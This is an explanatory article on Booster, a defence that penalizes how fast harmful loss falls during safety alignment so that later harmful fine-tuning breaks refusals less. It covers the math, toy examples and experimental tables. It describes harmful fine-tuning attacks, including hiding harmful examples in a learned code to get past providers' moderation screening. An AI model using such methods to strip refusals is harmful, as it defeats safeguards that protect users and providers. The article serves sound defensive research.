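# Slowing the fall of harmful loss during safety alignment, as a defence against later fine-tuning attacks

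## Fine-tuning services, harmful data and the alignment stage

Safety alignment trains a large language model to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. In a harmful fine-tuning attack, someone trains an aligned model further on examples that include harmful questions with compliant answers, and the model often stops refusing. One family of defences tries to prepare the model for this during alignment. One such defence, *Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), simulates a small amount of harmful training during alignment and penalizes the model for how much it would learn from that training.

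### Fine-tuning as a service

Fine-tuning a model means continuing its training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Several providers sell this as a service. The customer uploads example conversations, and the provider trains one of its models on them, hosts the result and gives the customer access through an API. *Booster* (Huang, 2025), a set of conference slides on the method, gives two simple examples of what a customer might create, a chatbot that answers every question sarcastically and one that imitates the customer's messages to a partner.

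Research on the attack divides a fine-tuning service into two stages. In the alignment stage, the provider takes a pre-trained model, which has learned to continue text but not to refuse anything, and trains it on examples of refusals. The simplest technique is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce answers written for it. In the fine-tuning stage, the provider trains the aligned model on a customer's data. Alignment happens once, but fine-tuning is repeated for every customer.

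A provider could in principle repeat the alignment after each customer's job. In their survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) give two reasons why providers generally do not. Alignment datasets are large, so repeating the training for each request takes too much compute, and the extra training may damage the skill the customer paid for.

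OpenAI's fine-tuning interface was the standard example in the early papers, but the company is now closing it. According to OpenAI's published timeline, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to start jobs on May 7, 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on July 2. The remaining customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027, and their existing fine-tuned models will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models. Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Google sells supervised fine-tuning of its Gemini models, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models such as Meta's Llama 3.1. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that customers could train OpenAI's o4-mini from more than a dozen regions, and in May it listed GPT-5 fine-tuning as available to approved customers. Both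 Microsoft offerings use reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards the model's own answers according to a grader's score. Most work on harmful fine-tuning, including Booster, assumes supervised fine-tuning.

### The attack, and who controls what

Customers can upload harmful examples without ill intent. In Huang's slides, the customer who builds a companion chatbot from private messages includes one exchange about $100 found in the street, where the reply is to keep the money because the speaker has lost a job and needs groceries. A customer who does not read through thousands of such messages will upload that one with the rest. An attacker adds harmful examples deliberately, either to get a model that answers forbidden questions or, in a scenario from the survey, to embarrass the provider, whose own servers would then deliver the harmful answers. Huang and colleagues say the accidental case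 is more common but give no figures.

In the formal version of the attack, the customer uploads *n* examples, and a share *p* of them, called the harmful ratio, pair a harmful question with a compliant answer. The Booster experiments use *n* = 1,000 and *p* = 0.1 by default, so 100 examples are harmful and 900 are ordinary. According to the survey, the Shadow Alignment attack of 2023 subverted a model's alignment with just 100 malicious examples. The case *p* = 0 is ordinary fine-tuning, which can also weaken refusals, though usually less.

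After the first published attacks, OpenAI and Google began screening uploaded training data with moderation models, which, according to the survey, made the crude version of the attack less effective. Attackers responded by hiding the harmful content, for example by first teaching the model a code with harmless material and then uploading the harmful examples in that code. The usual threat model therefore assumes that the provider cannot separate the harmful examples from the rest. This assumption is pessimistic for plain harmful text but fairly realistic for encoded text.

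The survey assumes that the customer controls only the data, while the provider chooses the training algorithm and all its settings. Commercial services give customers more control. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* describes three settings that customers can change (the number of passes over the data, the size of the training steps and the number of examples per step), and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* has fields for the first two and for the size of the trainable add-on. Both companies recommend their defaults for a first attempt. A provider could cap these settings, and a defence that works only at mild ones depends on the provider doing so.

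Attackers have much more control when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who holds the weights and chooses the data, training objective, algorithm, schedule and number of updates. The defender acts once, before release. Booster was designed for hosted fine-tuning services, but its whole effect is in the weights, so a developer can also apply it before publishing a model. Critics have tested it in this harsher setting too.

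### What happens in a training step

A language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. The loss on an example is higher when the model assigns the target answer a lower probability. For a single token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the token's probability, which is about 0.11 for a probability of 90% and about 4.6 for a probability of 1%. The loss on a dataset is the average over its answers.

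Two average losses recur throughout the subject, both functions of the model's weights, *w*. The alignment loss, *f*(*w*), is the average loss on harmful prompts with safe answers. The harmful loss, *h*(*w*), is the average loss on harmful prompts with harmful answers, and it falls as the model learns to comply with such prompts.

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights the opposite way. A gradient step computes

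*w*_new = *w* − *η* × gradient,

where *η*, the learning rate, sets the length of the step.

Suppose a toy model has a single weight, *w*, and answers a harmful prompt with one token, either a compliant one or a refusal. It gives the compliant token the probability 1/(1 + e^(−*w*)). At *w* = −2 that probability is 0.12 and the harmful loss is 2.13. The gradient of this loss is the probability minus one, or −0.88. With a learning rate of 0.5, the new weight is −2 − 0.5 × (−0.88) = −1.56, which raises the probability of compliance to 0.17 and lowers the harmful loss to 1.75. Five more steps raise the probability to 0.54, so the model complies more often than it refuses. A harmful example in a customer's data acts in the same way on the billions of weights in a real model.

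Each training step uses a small batch of examples, and an epoch is one full pass through the data. The default attack on Booster runs for 20 epochs with batches of ten, or 2,000 steps. Each batch contains one harmful example on average, and the model trains on every harmful example 20 times.

Most language-model training uses the Adam optimizer instead of plain gradient steps. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's recent gradients and another of their squares, and it divides the first by the square root of the second before multiplying by the learning rate. A weight with small but consistent gradients therefore moves about as far as one with large gradients. This matters for defence because halving every gradient hardly changes Adam's steps. The Booster experiments use AdamW, a variant that also pulls the weights slightly toward zero at each step.

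Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number of weights to train. It freezes the model's large weight matrices, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen one, and trains only the thin matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. Two thin matrices of rank 32, the rank used in the Booster experiments, have 262,144, or roughly 1.6% as many. According to the survey, this suits a service with many customers because training is cheaper and the provider needs to store only a small add-on for each customer.

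### The defender's data and the two measures

Alignment-stage defences usually assume that the provider has two datasets to train on before any customer arrives. The alignment dataset pairs harmful prompts with safe answers, and the harmful dataset pairs harmful prompts with answers that comply. *Antibody* (2026), a paper on a related defence, illustrates the first with a question about making a bomb and an apology, and the second with a question about writing a software virus and a real answer. Both kinds of pair are publicly available, most prominently in BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers with safety labels that Ji and colleagues released in 2023.

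In Booster's evaluation, the defender's 5,000 safe pairs and 5,000 harmful pairs come from an enriched version of BeaverTails, and the attacker's harmful examples also come from BeaverTails. The defender never trains on the attacker's examples, a condition the survey requires because a defence against known data would be meaningless. But the defender's and attacker's harmful data share a distribution, with the same kinds of question in the same style. A real attacker has no reason to keep to that style, so this assumption favours the defender.

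BeaverTails also supplies the test. The harmful score is the percentage of a model's answers to harmful prompts that a moderation model released with the dataset labels unsafe. Booster measures it after fine-tuning, on 1,000 BeaverTails prompts unseen in training. An undefended Llama2-7B, aligned by plain SFT, scores 1.3 after fine-tuning on purely ordinary data, 33.7 when 10% of the data is harmful and 61.7 at 20%. With 1,000 prompts, a score near 34 has a margin of sampling error of about three points either way, so small gaps between methods mean little.

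Fine-tune accuracy is the fine-tuned model's score on the customer's own task. On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the model must label the sentiment correctly, and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it must reach the right final answer. On AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, ChatGPT rates the answers. Scores on different tasks are not comparable. In the default attack, the undefended Llama2-7B reaches 93% on SST2 and 15% on GSM8K. The AlpacaEval score is based on only 122 prompts.

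A defence has to do well on both harmful score and task accuracy, since a model that produced gibberish would have a low harmful score. The attack barely affects task accuracy. On SST2, the undefended model's accuracy stays at about 93% whether 10% or 20% of the fine-tuning data is harmful, so a customer who checks only the task will notice nothing wrong. Neither measure covers general ability outside the customer's task. Zloczower and colleagues measure this separately because an attacker who holds the weights wants a model that is still competent.

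### Where a defence can act

Researchers classify defences by when they intervene. Alignment-stage defences change how the provider teaches refusal, so that the refusals survive later training. They include Booster, as well as Vaccine, RepNoise and TAR, which often serve as comparisons. Fine-tuning-stage defences change how the provider trains on the customer's data. Lisa, for example, alternates between the alignment dataset and the customer's examples and limits how far each phase can move the weights. Post-fine-tuning defences repair the model afterwards, for instance by removing weights that contribute to harmful answers, as Antidote does. The survey adds a fourth, earlier stage, when developers filter dangerous material out of the pre-training text.

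Providers have an economic reason to add defences at the alignment stage, because any extra computation there is done once, whereas a defence in either later stage adds computation to every request. This is central to Huang and colleagues' case for Booster, which takes about three times as long as SFT in the alignment stage and adds no computation in the fine-tuning stage. The advantage grows with the number of customers, so a provider with only a few would gain little.

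The provider must fix an alignment-stage defence before seeing the customer's data, so it cannot adjust the defence to a larger share of harmful data or a longer training run. Booster reports that the harmful score still climbs as the share of harmful data rises, and calls this a common weakness of alignment-stage methods. How well such a defence works depends partly on what information about the attack is available beforehand. Vaccine uses only harmful prompts with safe answers, while Booster also uses a harmful dataset to estimate how quickly harmful loss would fall once an attack began.

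## The penalty on how fast harmful loss falls

The case for Booster's penalty starts from a small experiment on what harmful data does to an aligned model.

### Training on harmful data and on film reviews

Huang and colleagues aligned a Llama2-7B model, then fine-tuned it in two separate runs, one using only harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails and the other using only SST2 film-review sentences. At various points they measured the harmful score, as well as the harmful loss on both the harmful examples used in training and harmful examples the model had never seen.

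In the harmful run, the harmful score rose substantially and both harmful losses fell. In the SST2 run, the harmful score hardly moved and harmful loss rose slightly. Huang and colleagues conclude that harmful perturbations, their term for single gradient steps on harmful data, break the alignment.

Gradient steps lower the loss on the examples they use, so harmful loss on the training examples was bound to fall. The fall on unseen examples is more informative, because it suggests that the model became more willing to comply in general and did not merely memorize particular answers. The SST2 run also shows that further training does not undo refusals by itself. But SST2 is a mild test, because its correct answers are all one word, "positive" or "negative". Other kinds of ordinary data can weaken refusals even with no harmful examples in them, and harmful perturbation cannot explain those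 cases.

The first preprint called harmful perturbation the root cause of broken alignment. The abstract of the version published at ICLR 2025 calls it "a probable cause", although a later passage still uses "root reason". The weaker wording fits the evidence better, because the experiment does not test the idea against other explanations. The same group's earlier defence, Vaccine, was based on one such explanation, that fine-tuning shifts the model's hidden activations on the alignment data. The two explanations may describe a single process, because the activations shift only when the weights do.

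Huang and colleagues also suggest an idea based on the SST2 run, in which ordinary training raised harmful loss slightly. Alignment could prepare the model so that ordinary training raises harmful loss much more, which might cancel the effect of harmful examples in the same dataset. They leave this for future work and base Booster on their other observation, that harmful loss falls during harmful training.

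### The objective

Plain SFT alignment minimizes the alignment loss, *f*(*w*). Booster minimizes

*f*(*w*) + *λ* [ *h*(*w*) − *h*(*w* − *α* ∇*h*(*w*)/‖∇*h*(*w*)‖) ].

The gradient of the harmful loss is ∇*h*(*w*), and ‖∇*h*(*w*)‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing the gradient by its length gives a vector of length 1 in the direction in which harmful loss rises fastest. Subtracting *α* times this vector moves the weights a distance *α* the opposite way, as a training step on harmful data would. The last term is therefore the harmful loss after a simulated attack of one step.

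The bracketed term is the attenuation penalty, the amount by which that step would reduce harmful loss. The penalty strength, *λ*, sets the penalty's weight relative to the alignment loss. If *λ* or *α* is zero, the penalty disappears and Booster becomes plain SFT. The division keeps the simulated step the same length whether harmful loss is steep or nearly flat at the current weights.

The penalty depends only on how far a simulated step would lower harmful loss, not on the starting level. Suppose the step would cut one model's harmful loss from 4.0 to 3.5 and another's from 1.7 to 1.6. The penalties are 0.5 and 0.1, so the second model has the smaller penalty even though it assigns harmful answers a higher probability. TAR, a defence released about a month earlier, uses a similar simulation but rewards a high harmful loss after the attack.

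### Why the penalty shrinks the harmful gradient

The two harmful losses in the bracket belong to points that lie close together, so a Taylor expansion gives a good estimate of their difference. Write *g* for the harmful gradient ∇*h*(*w*), *u* for its direction *g*/‖*g*‖, and *H* for the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. Then

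drop ≈ *α*‖*g*‖ − ½*α*² *u*ᵀ*Hu*.

The first term is slope times distance. The second corrects for curvature, since *u*ᵀ*Hu* is the rate at which the slope changes along the step. When the curvature is positive, the loss flattens out as it falls, so the drop is a little smaller than the first term alone.

For example, in a model with one weight, let *h* = *w*²/2, *w* = 2 and *α* = 0.1. The harmful loss and its gradient are both 2. The simulated step moves the weight by *α* to 1.9, where the loss is 1.805, a drop of 0.195. The slope term is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and the curvature term is 0.005. Their difference equals the drop exactly because this loss is quadratic.

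For a small *α*, then, the penalty is approximately *λα*‖*g*‖, which is proportional to the length of the harmful gradient. In this approximation, *λ* and *α* matter only through their product. Booster therefore steers alignment towards final weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat.

A small harmful gradient helps during fine-tuning because a training step adds up the gradients of all the examples in a batch. A typical batch in the default attack has one harmful example and nine ordinary ones, so if the harmful example's gradient is small, the ordinary examples determine most of the step. The Adam optimizer weakens this protection because it rescales each weight's movement by the recent size of its gradients. This largely undoes the shrinkage for weights that only the harmful examples affect. Where ordinary examples also affect a weight, the rescaling depends mostly on their larger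 gradients, so the harmful contribution stays small. On this reasoning, the penalty should protect better against an attack that mixes harmful examples with ordinary ones than against a dataset made up entirely of harmful examples.

The objective also covers only the slope at the aligned weights, whereas the default attack moves away from them over 2,000 steps, and *h* could be steeper after the first few hundred. *Antibody* points out the related problem that even small harmful gradients can add up over many updates.

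### Earlier uses of the same term

Huang and colleagues credit earlier papers that used similar penalties for other problems. One used a normalized gradient step to make models resist backdoors, which are hidden triggers that cause bad behaviour. Another used such a penalty to craft adversarial inputs that fool several models at once.

The most similar penalty is one designed to improve generalization, a model's ability to do well on examples outside its training set. *Penalizing Gradient Norm for Efficiently Improving Generalization in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhang and Hu, 2022) added the length of the training loss's gradient to the loss itself. This was meant to steer image classifiers towards flat minima, regions of weight space where the loss changes little when the weights move a short distance. One network misclassified 18.99% of the test images in Cifar100, a standard image benchmark,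 after ordinary training and 16.02% with the penalty.

In Zhao and colleagues' method, the two parts of the objective are compatible, because the gradient of the training loss is zero at any minimum of that loss. Booster reduces the alignment loss but flattens the harmful loss. These two aims can conflict, since a model that refuses well need not have a flat harmful loss.

The other precursor is meta-learning, which trains a model to learn new tasks quickly. Finn, Abbeel and Levine, in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), simulated a gradient step on each practice task during training and minimized the loss measured after the step. Booster also measures a loss after a simulated step, but it does so to slow later learning from harmful data.

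### The update and the term it leaves out

To train on the objective, the provider needs the gradient of the penalty. The first half of the bracket contributes ∇*h*(*w*). The second half is harder. Write *w*′ for the weights after the simulated step. A small change in *w* moves *w*′ along with it, and it also turns the direction *u* in which the step goes, because *u* depends on *w*. The chain rule gives the exact gradient of the penalty as

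∇*h*(*w*) − ∇*h*(*w*′) + (*α*/‖*g*‖) *HP*∇*h*(*w*′),

where *P* removes from a vector whatever part lies along *u*. The last term accounts for the turning.

Huang and colleagues treat the dependence of *w*′ on *w* as constant, which deletes the last term. The update that Booster performs is

*w*_new = *w* − *η* ( ∇*f*(*w*) + *λ* [ ∇*h*(*w*) − ∇*h*(*w*′) ] ).

It needs three gradients per step, where SFT needs one.

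The stated reason for deleting the term is the amount of computation the Hessian requires. For one LoRA matrix of 262,144 trainable weights, the full Hessian would have nearly 69 billion entries. However, the deleted term needs only the product of the Hessian with a single vector, which one more backward pass through the network can compute. Deleting the term therefore saves time but isn't needed to make the computation feasible. In meta-learning, leaving out the corresponding term made the network computation roughly 33% faster.

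Huang and colleagues justify the deletion by citing this meta-learning precedent. On MiniImagenet, a benchmark for recognizing new kinds of image from a few examples, Finn and colleagues found that performance was nearly the same without second derivatives. They suggest this is partly because networks built from ReLU units, a simple kind of artificial neuron, are almost linear over short distances, so the second derivatives may be close to zero. *On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) shows mathematically that omitting second derivatives adds an error to the gradient, and gives conditions under which this error does not affect convergence.

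That explanation does not apply to Booster. Booster keeps the difference ∇*h*(*w*) − ∇*h*(*w*′), which is approximately *αHu* and so also depends on second derivatives. If the second derivatives were close to zero, both this difference and the deleted part would be close to zero, and the penalty would hardly change the weights.

A better justification comes from the normalized step. The estimate that follows is an independent calculation and does not come from the Booster paper. The gradient after the simulated step is approximately *g* − *αHu*. Since *g* lies entirely along *u*, the operation *P* removes it and leaves −*αPHu*. The deleted term is therefore about

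−(*α*²/‖*g*‖) *HPHu*,

while the kept term is about *αHu*. The deleted term is of order *α*² and the kept one of order *α*, so a small step makes the deletion fairly harmless. Without the normalization, the two terms would be about equal in size, and Booster would be using only half of the penalty's gradient.

The formula also has ‖*g*‖ in the denominator, so the deleted term grows as the harmful gradient shrinks. For a model with two weights and the harmful loss *h* = *w*₁²/2 + 2*w*₂², again with *α* = 0.1, the gradient at the point (2, 0.5) is (2, 2). The kept term has length 0.29 and the deleted one 0.015, about 5% as much. At (0.2, 0.05) the gradient is ten times shorter. The kept term still has length 0.29, but the deleted one grows to 0.15, about 53% as much. In the earlier example with a single weight, the deleted term is exactly zero because the gradient cannot rotate.

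The approximation therefore gets worse as the penalty succeeds. How much this matters for Llama2-7B depends on how small the harmful gradient becomes during alignment. Huang and colleagues report only losses for the aligned model, and these do not determine the gradient's size. *Antibody* reports small harmful gradients after its own alignment. Its alignment update matches Booster's when its penalty strength is constant, but these gradients come from a different training run.

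Zhao and colleagues describe a practical limit on how short the step can be. Like Booster, their method approximates a product with the Hessian using the difference between two gradients, although their second point lies uphill on the loss and Booster's lies downhill. A long step makes the approximation crude, but a very short one makes the two gradients almost identical, so their difference loses precision. Booster's *α* is subject to both problems.

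### Which way the penalty moves a model

In the earlier example, where *h* = *w*²/2 and *w* = 2, the two harmful gradients are 2 and 1.9, so Booster's estimate of the penalty's gradient is 0.1. With a penalty strength of 5, a learning rate of 0.5 and no alignment loss, one update moves the weight from 2 to 1.75. The next simulated step would cut the loss by 0.17, compared with 0.195 before the update, so the penalty has shrunk as intended. But the same update has lowered the harmful loss from 2 to 1.53, making the model more likely to comply with harmful requests.

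The penalty lowers harmful loss where the curvature along the harmful gradient is positive, because the loss there becomes less steep as it falls. Where the curvature is negative, the penalty raises harmful loss. The quadratic example has positive curvature everywhere.

The toy model of refusal, with one weight and a choice between a compliant token and a refusing one, also has positive curvature everywhere. If *p* is its probability of complying, the length of its harmful gradient is 1 − *p*, which falls from almost 1 when the model almost never complies to zero when it always does. At *w* = −2, where *p* is 0.12, the penalty's gradient is about −0.011, which pushes the weight up towards compliance. The alignment loss has a gradient of 0.12, which pushes the weight down towards refusal. With *λ* = 5, the push towards refusal is about twice as strong as the penalty's push towards compliance.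 The two balance at a *λ* of about 11, and above that the penalty would make this model comply.

Only the alignment loss teaches the model to refuse. The penalty can be zero for a model that complies with everything, or for one so badly damaged that a harmful step changes nothing, and it works partly against the alignment loss. A real network has billions of weights and so far more freedom than the toy, which means training can find weights that keep refusals likely and still make harmful loss less steep. The objective depends on such weights existing.

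### Harmful loss during alignment

Huang and colleagues tracked both losses during the alignment stage, on Booster's alignment and harmful datasets. Both runs started from the same pre-trained model.

| Alignment step | SFT, alignment loss | SFT, harmful loss | Booster, alignment loss | Booster, harmful loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.284 | 1.582 | 1.284 | 1.582 |
| 1,000 | 0.308 | 2.287 | 0.323 | 1.572 |
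| 2,000 | 0.119 | 3.017 | 0.146 | 1.582 |
| 4,000 | 0.056 | 4.227 | 0.053 | 1.638 |
| 6,000 | 0.024 | 4.415 | 0.042 | 1.770 |
| 8,000 | 0.021 | 4.191 | 0.023 | 1.699 |
| 10,000 | 0.013 | 3.920 | 0.019 | 1.736 |

Plain SFT never trains on harmful answers, yet its harmful loss more than doubles, from 1.582 to 3.920, because learning to refuse also makes harmful answers less likely. Under Booster, the alignment loss falls almost as far as under plain SFT, to 0.019, but the harmful loss rises by only 0.154. The direction of the penalty explains this pattern well, since it pushes harmful loss down at nearly the same rate as learning to refuse raises it.

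The result seems to conflict with the claim in *Antibody* that minimizing the alignment loss forces the model to keep a high harmful loss. *Antibody* uses this claim to answer the worry that a closely related objective would encourage harmful outputs. In Booster's run, the alignment loss came close to zero while harmful loss stayed near its level in the pre-trained model, which had no refusal training.

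Huang and colleagues then fine-tuned both aligned models on data that was 10% harmful. The SFT model's harmful loss started high and fell drastically over 2,000 steps, while the Booster model's started low and fell slowly. By the end, the SFT model's harmful loss was significantly lower than Booster's. The pattern was mostly the same on harmful examples that neither model had seen in training. The SFT model's harmful score rose to a high value and still appeared to be climbing at step 2,000, while Booster's rose little.

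Booster's lower starting loss is only part of the explanation at most for its slower fall. Its loss started at about 1.7, which left less room to fall than the SFT model's start near 4, but the SFT model's loss fell past Booster's starting level and ended well below Booster's loss at the same point. The comparison is still a weak test of whether the slower fall protects the refusals, because both were measured in the same two runs, and anything else that Booster's training changed in the model would affect both.

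### How a model can refuse with a low harmful loss

Huang and colleagues describe the Booster model's low starting harmful loss as a strange phenomenon. In the original experiment, harmful scores rose as harmful loss fell, which suggests that a model starting with a low harmful loss should already be inclined to comply with harmful requests. But before any fine-tuning, a Gemma2-9B model aligned with Booster had a harmful score of only 0.7, against 1.5 for one aligned by SFT. That is 7 unsafe answers against 15 if the test used the usual 1,000 prompts. These scores come from a different model than the default Llama2-7B, but they are too low for a Booster model that complied freely.

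A plausible explanation is the way the loss is averaged. The loss on an answer is the sum of the losses on its tokens, each computed as if the model had already produced all the tokens before it. The pre-trained model's harmful loss of 1.582 must be an average per token, since the total for a whole paragraph would be far larger. Booster's final value of 1.736 corresponds to a typical probability of about 18% for each token of the harmful answer, and SFT's 3.920 to about 2%.

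Whether a model refuses depends mostly on how it begins its answer. For example, a harmful answer of 100 tokens might have a loss of 9 on the first token, a probability of roughly one in 8,000, and an average loss of about 1.66 on the other 99. The average over all 100 would be 1.736. Such a model would refuse almost every time a user asked the question, even though its harmful loss was low. If someone supplied the opening words, however, the rest of the answer would be about as predictable to it as to the pre-trained model.

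On this account, SFT makes the whole text of a harmful answer unlikely, including the parts the model would never reach, and fine-tuning on harmful examples quickly reverses this. Booster would not make most of that text unlikely, so the model would have less to learn from harmful examples. The same account suggests a weakness in the penalty. The harmful loss is an average over tokens, so in a 100-token answer the slope of the first token's loss is divided by 100. The penalty could therefore be small while the first token remained easy to change.

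None of this is established for Booster. The paper reports harmful loss for whole answers, and the split between the first token and the rest is an illustration chosen to match the published average. Huang and colleagues conjecture that smoothing the harmful loss changes how much learning to refuse also makes harmful answers less likely. This restates the pattern in the losses more than it explains it, and it is compatible with the account based on opening tokens. Measuring harmful loss separately for the first few tokens and for the rest, before and after an attack, would test that account directly.

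## The training procedure, its settings and its cost

Booster needs three gradients per step, each requiring a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass for the gradient.

### One training step

At each step, Booster draws one batch of harmful prompts with safe answers and one batch of harmful prompts with harmful answers. Huang and colleagues specify the rest of the step as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the alignment loss on the safe batch.
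2. Compute the gradient of the harmful loss on the harmful batch.
3. Divide the harmful gradient by its length, multiply it by the inner step size, *α*, and subtract the result from a copy of the weights. This produces the trial weights.
4. Compute the gradient of the harmful loss at the trial weights, on the same harmful batch.
5. Subtract this gradient from the harmful gradient at the original weights, multiply the difference by *λ*, add the alignment gradient, and use the sum to update the original weights.

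Booster uses the trial weights only to compute the gradient in step 4 and then discards them, so training never applies the harmful step to the model.

The two-weight model used earlier, with harmful loss *h* = *w*₁²/2 + 2*w*₂², illustrates the arithmetic. At the point (2, 0.5) the harmful gradient is (2, 2), with length 2.83. With *α* = 0.1, the trial step lowers each weight by 0.071, to (1.929, 0.429), where the harmful gradient is (1.929, 1.717). The difference between the two gradients is (0.071, 0.283), and multiplying it by *λ* = 5 gives (0.354, 1.414). Suppose the alignment gradient is (−1, −0.5), so that learning to refuse means raising both weights. Adding it to the scaled difference gives (−0.646, 0.914), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the new weights are (2.065, 0.409).

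The alignment loss alone would have raised both weights. The penalty lowers *w*₂ instead, because the harmful loss curves four times as sharply along *w*₂ as along *w*₁. Another trial step from the new weights would cut harmful loss by 0.253, compared with 0.270 before the update.

In this example the two harmful gradients are almost equal, and Booster uses only the small difference between them. This is a good reason to use the same harmful batch in steps 2 and 4, because the variation between different batches could easily be larger than the effect of the trial step.

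The update formula in the Booster paper describes plain gradient steps, but the experiments use the AdamW optimizer for the final update. The trial step, which simulates the attack, is still a plain gradient step of fixed length on purely harmful data. The real attack instead uses AdamW on batches of mostly ordinary data.

### Default settings

Booster's defaults are a penalty strength of *λ* = 5 and an inner step size of *α* = 0.1. The provider trains LoRA matrices of rank 32 for 20 epochs, using 5,000 safe pairs and 5,000 harmful pairs in batches of ten. An epoch is a pass over the safe pairs, so alignment takes 10,000 steps. The learning rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴, and AdamW's weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, is 0.1. LoRA's own alpha setting is 4. It only scales what the LoRA matrices add to the model's weights and is unrelated to Booster's *α*.

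The later fine-tuning on customer data uses a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, 50 times smaller than the rate used for alignment. Huang and colleagues state that their code follows the published algorithm without additional tricks.

By a rough independent estimate, the simulated attack at the default *α* of 0.1 moves the weights about as far as two or three steps of the actual fine-tuning attack, which has 2,000. The estimate assumes that LoRA adapts two matrices in each of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, a common choice that gives about 16.8 million trainable weights. AdamW usually moves each weight by about the learning rate or less, so one fine-tuning step covers a distance of at most about 0.04 (10⁻⁵ times the square root of 16.8 million). The simulated attack lowers harmful loss more than an AdamW step of equal length, because it moves in the direction that lowers that loss fastest.

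### Penalty strength and inner step size

Huang and colleagues varied *λ* and *α* one at a time and measured the harmful score after the default attack on SST2. The table lists results from both tests in order of *λα*, because in the small-step approximation the two settings matter only through their product.

| *λ* | *α* | *λα* | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 31.80 | 93.35 |
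| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 25.60 | 93.35 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.70 | 92.78 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 8.30 | 93.23 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 2 | 5.20 | 93.46 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 72.40 | 92.66 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 | 23.40 | 93.58 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 78.00 | 89.11 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 77.20 | 93.58 |

At the low end, the penalty is zero or too weak to give more than a little protection.

At the high end of the *λ* range, Booster is much worse than no defence, with harmful scores of 72 to 78. That is more than twice the 33.70 of a model aligned with plain SFT and attacked in the same way. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model can no longer minimize the alignment loss well when *λ* is large. That fits the earlier toy model of refusal, where the penalty outweighs the alignment loss above a *λ* of about 11. Llama2-7B still did well at 20, so the toy model explains why raising *λ* eventually causes failure but doesn't predict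 the value at which failure begins.

Huang and colleagues warn that a large *α* may make training unstable, and that a step that is too long may no longer resemble what real harmful data does to the weights. The toy model suggests that the penalty may also push towards compliance more strongly than the alignment loss pushes towards refusal. At the model's starting weight of −2 and with *λ* = 5, the penalty's push is about half as strong as the alignment loss's when *α* is 0.1, more than twice as strong when *α* is 0.5, and about six times as strong when *α* is 1.

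The table also shows where the small-step approximation fails. Two settings had the same product *λα* of 5, but *λ* = 50 with *α* = 0.1 gave a harmful score of 23.40, while *λ* = 5 with *α* = 1 gave 78.00. Settings with products of 2 and 2.5 gave 5.20 and 72.40. At *α* = 0.5 and above, step length affects the score separately from the penalty weight. Booster leaves a term out of its gradient that grows with the square of *α*, and this term should also be largest in that range, compared with the terms Booster keeps.

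Fine-tune accuracy barely reflects these failures. It stays near 93% in every row except *α* = 1, where it drops to 89.11%. A provider would have to run its own test attacks to detect the failures.

Both *α* = 0.01 and *λ* = 20 gave lower harmful scores than the defaults, but the differences may not be meaningful. Huang and colleagues report one score for each setting, with no spread across repeated runs, and other results in the paper suggest that scores vary considerably between runs. Booster with *α* = 0 is equivalent to plain SFT, yet the two scored 31.80 and 33.70. In the test of dataset size, Booster with 5,000 harmful examples scored 4.00, but the default configuration, which also uses 5,000, scored 8.30 elsewhere. Sampling error on 1,000 test prompts is too small to explain the second gap, and Huang and colleagues don't say whether any other setting differed.

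Huang and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the settings is a limitation of the method. The best *λ* and *α* differ between customer tasks, but the provider aligns the model once and must use the same settings for every customer. The researchers say that a single good set is challenging to find and may not be the best for any particular task. Their main comparison therefore uses the same values for all four tasks.

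*Antibody* tries to reduce this dependence on a fixed *λ* by recalculating it at every step. Its rule raises *λ* when the alignment gradient opposes the penalty and lowers it when the two agree. On AGNEWS, a task of sorting news articles into four topics, this reduced Booster's harmful score from 15.88 to 8.97. The paper describes the improvement as consistent across tasks. However, in its separate test of each component on GSM8K, alignment with the adaptive penalty alone scored 13.02, compared with 9.06 for Booster with a constant *λ*. The rule also has its own constant to set, so some tuning is still needed.

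### How much data the defence needs

Huang and colleagues also varied the number of harmful examples available to the defender.

| Harmful examples | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful score | 65.90 | 61.00 | 54.00 | 5.10 | 2.30 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Fine-tune accuracy | 94.15 | 93.12 | 93.81 | 91.86 | 93.00 | 93.23 | 93.46 |

They conclude that about 50 examples are enough to simulate harmful training accurately, but that very small numbers are not. Fifty is a small number, since it would provide only three or four examples for each of the 14 categories of harm in BeaverTails. The result depends on the defender's examples coming from the same distribution as the attacker's. It also changes very abruptly between 20 and 50 examples, and they tested no sizes in between.

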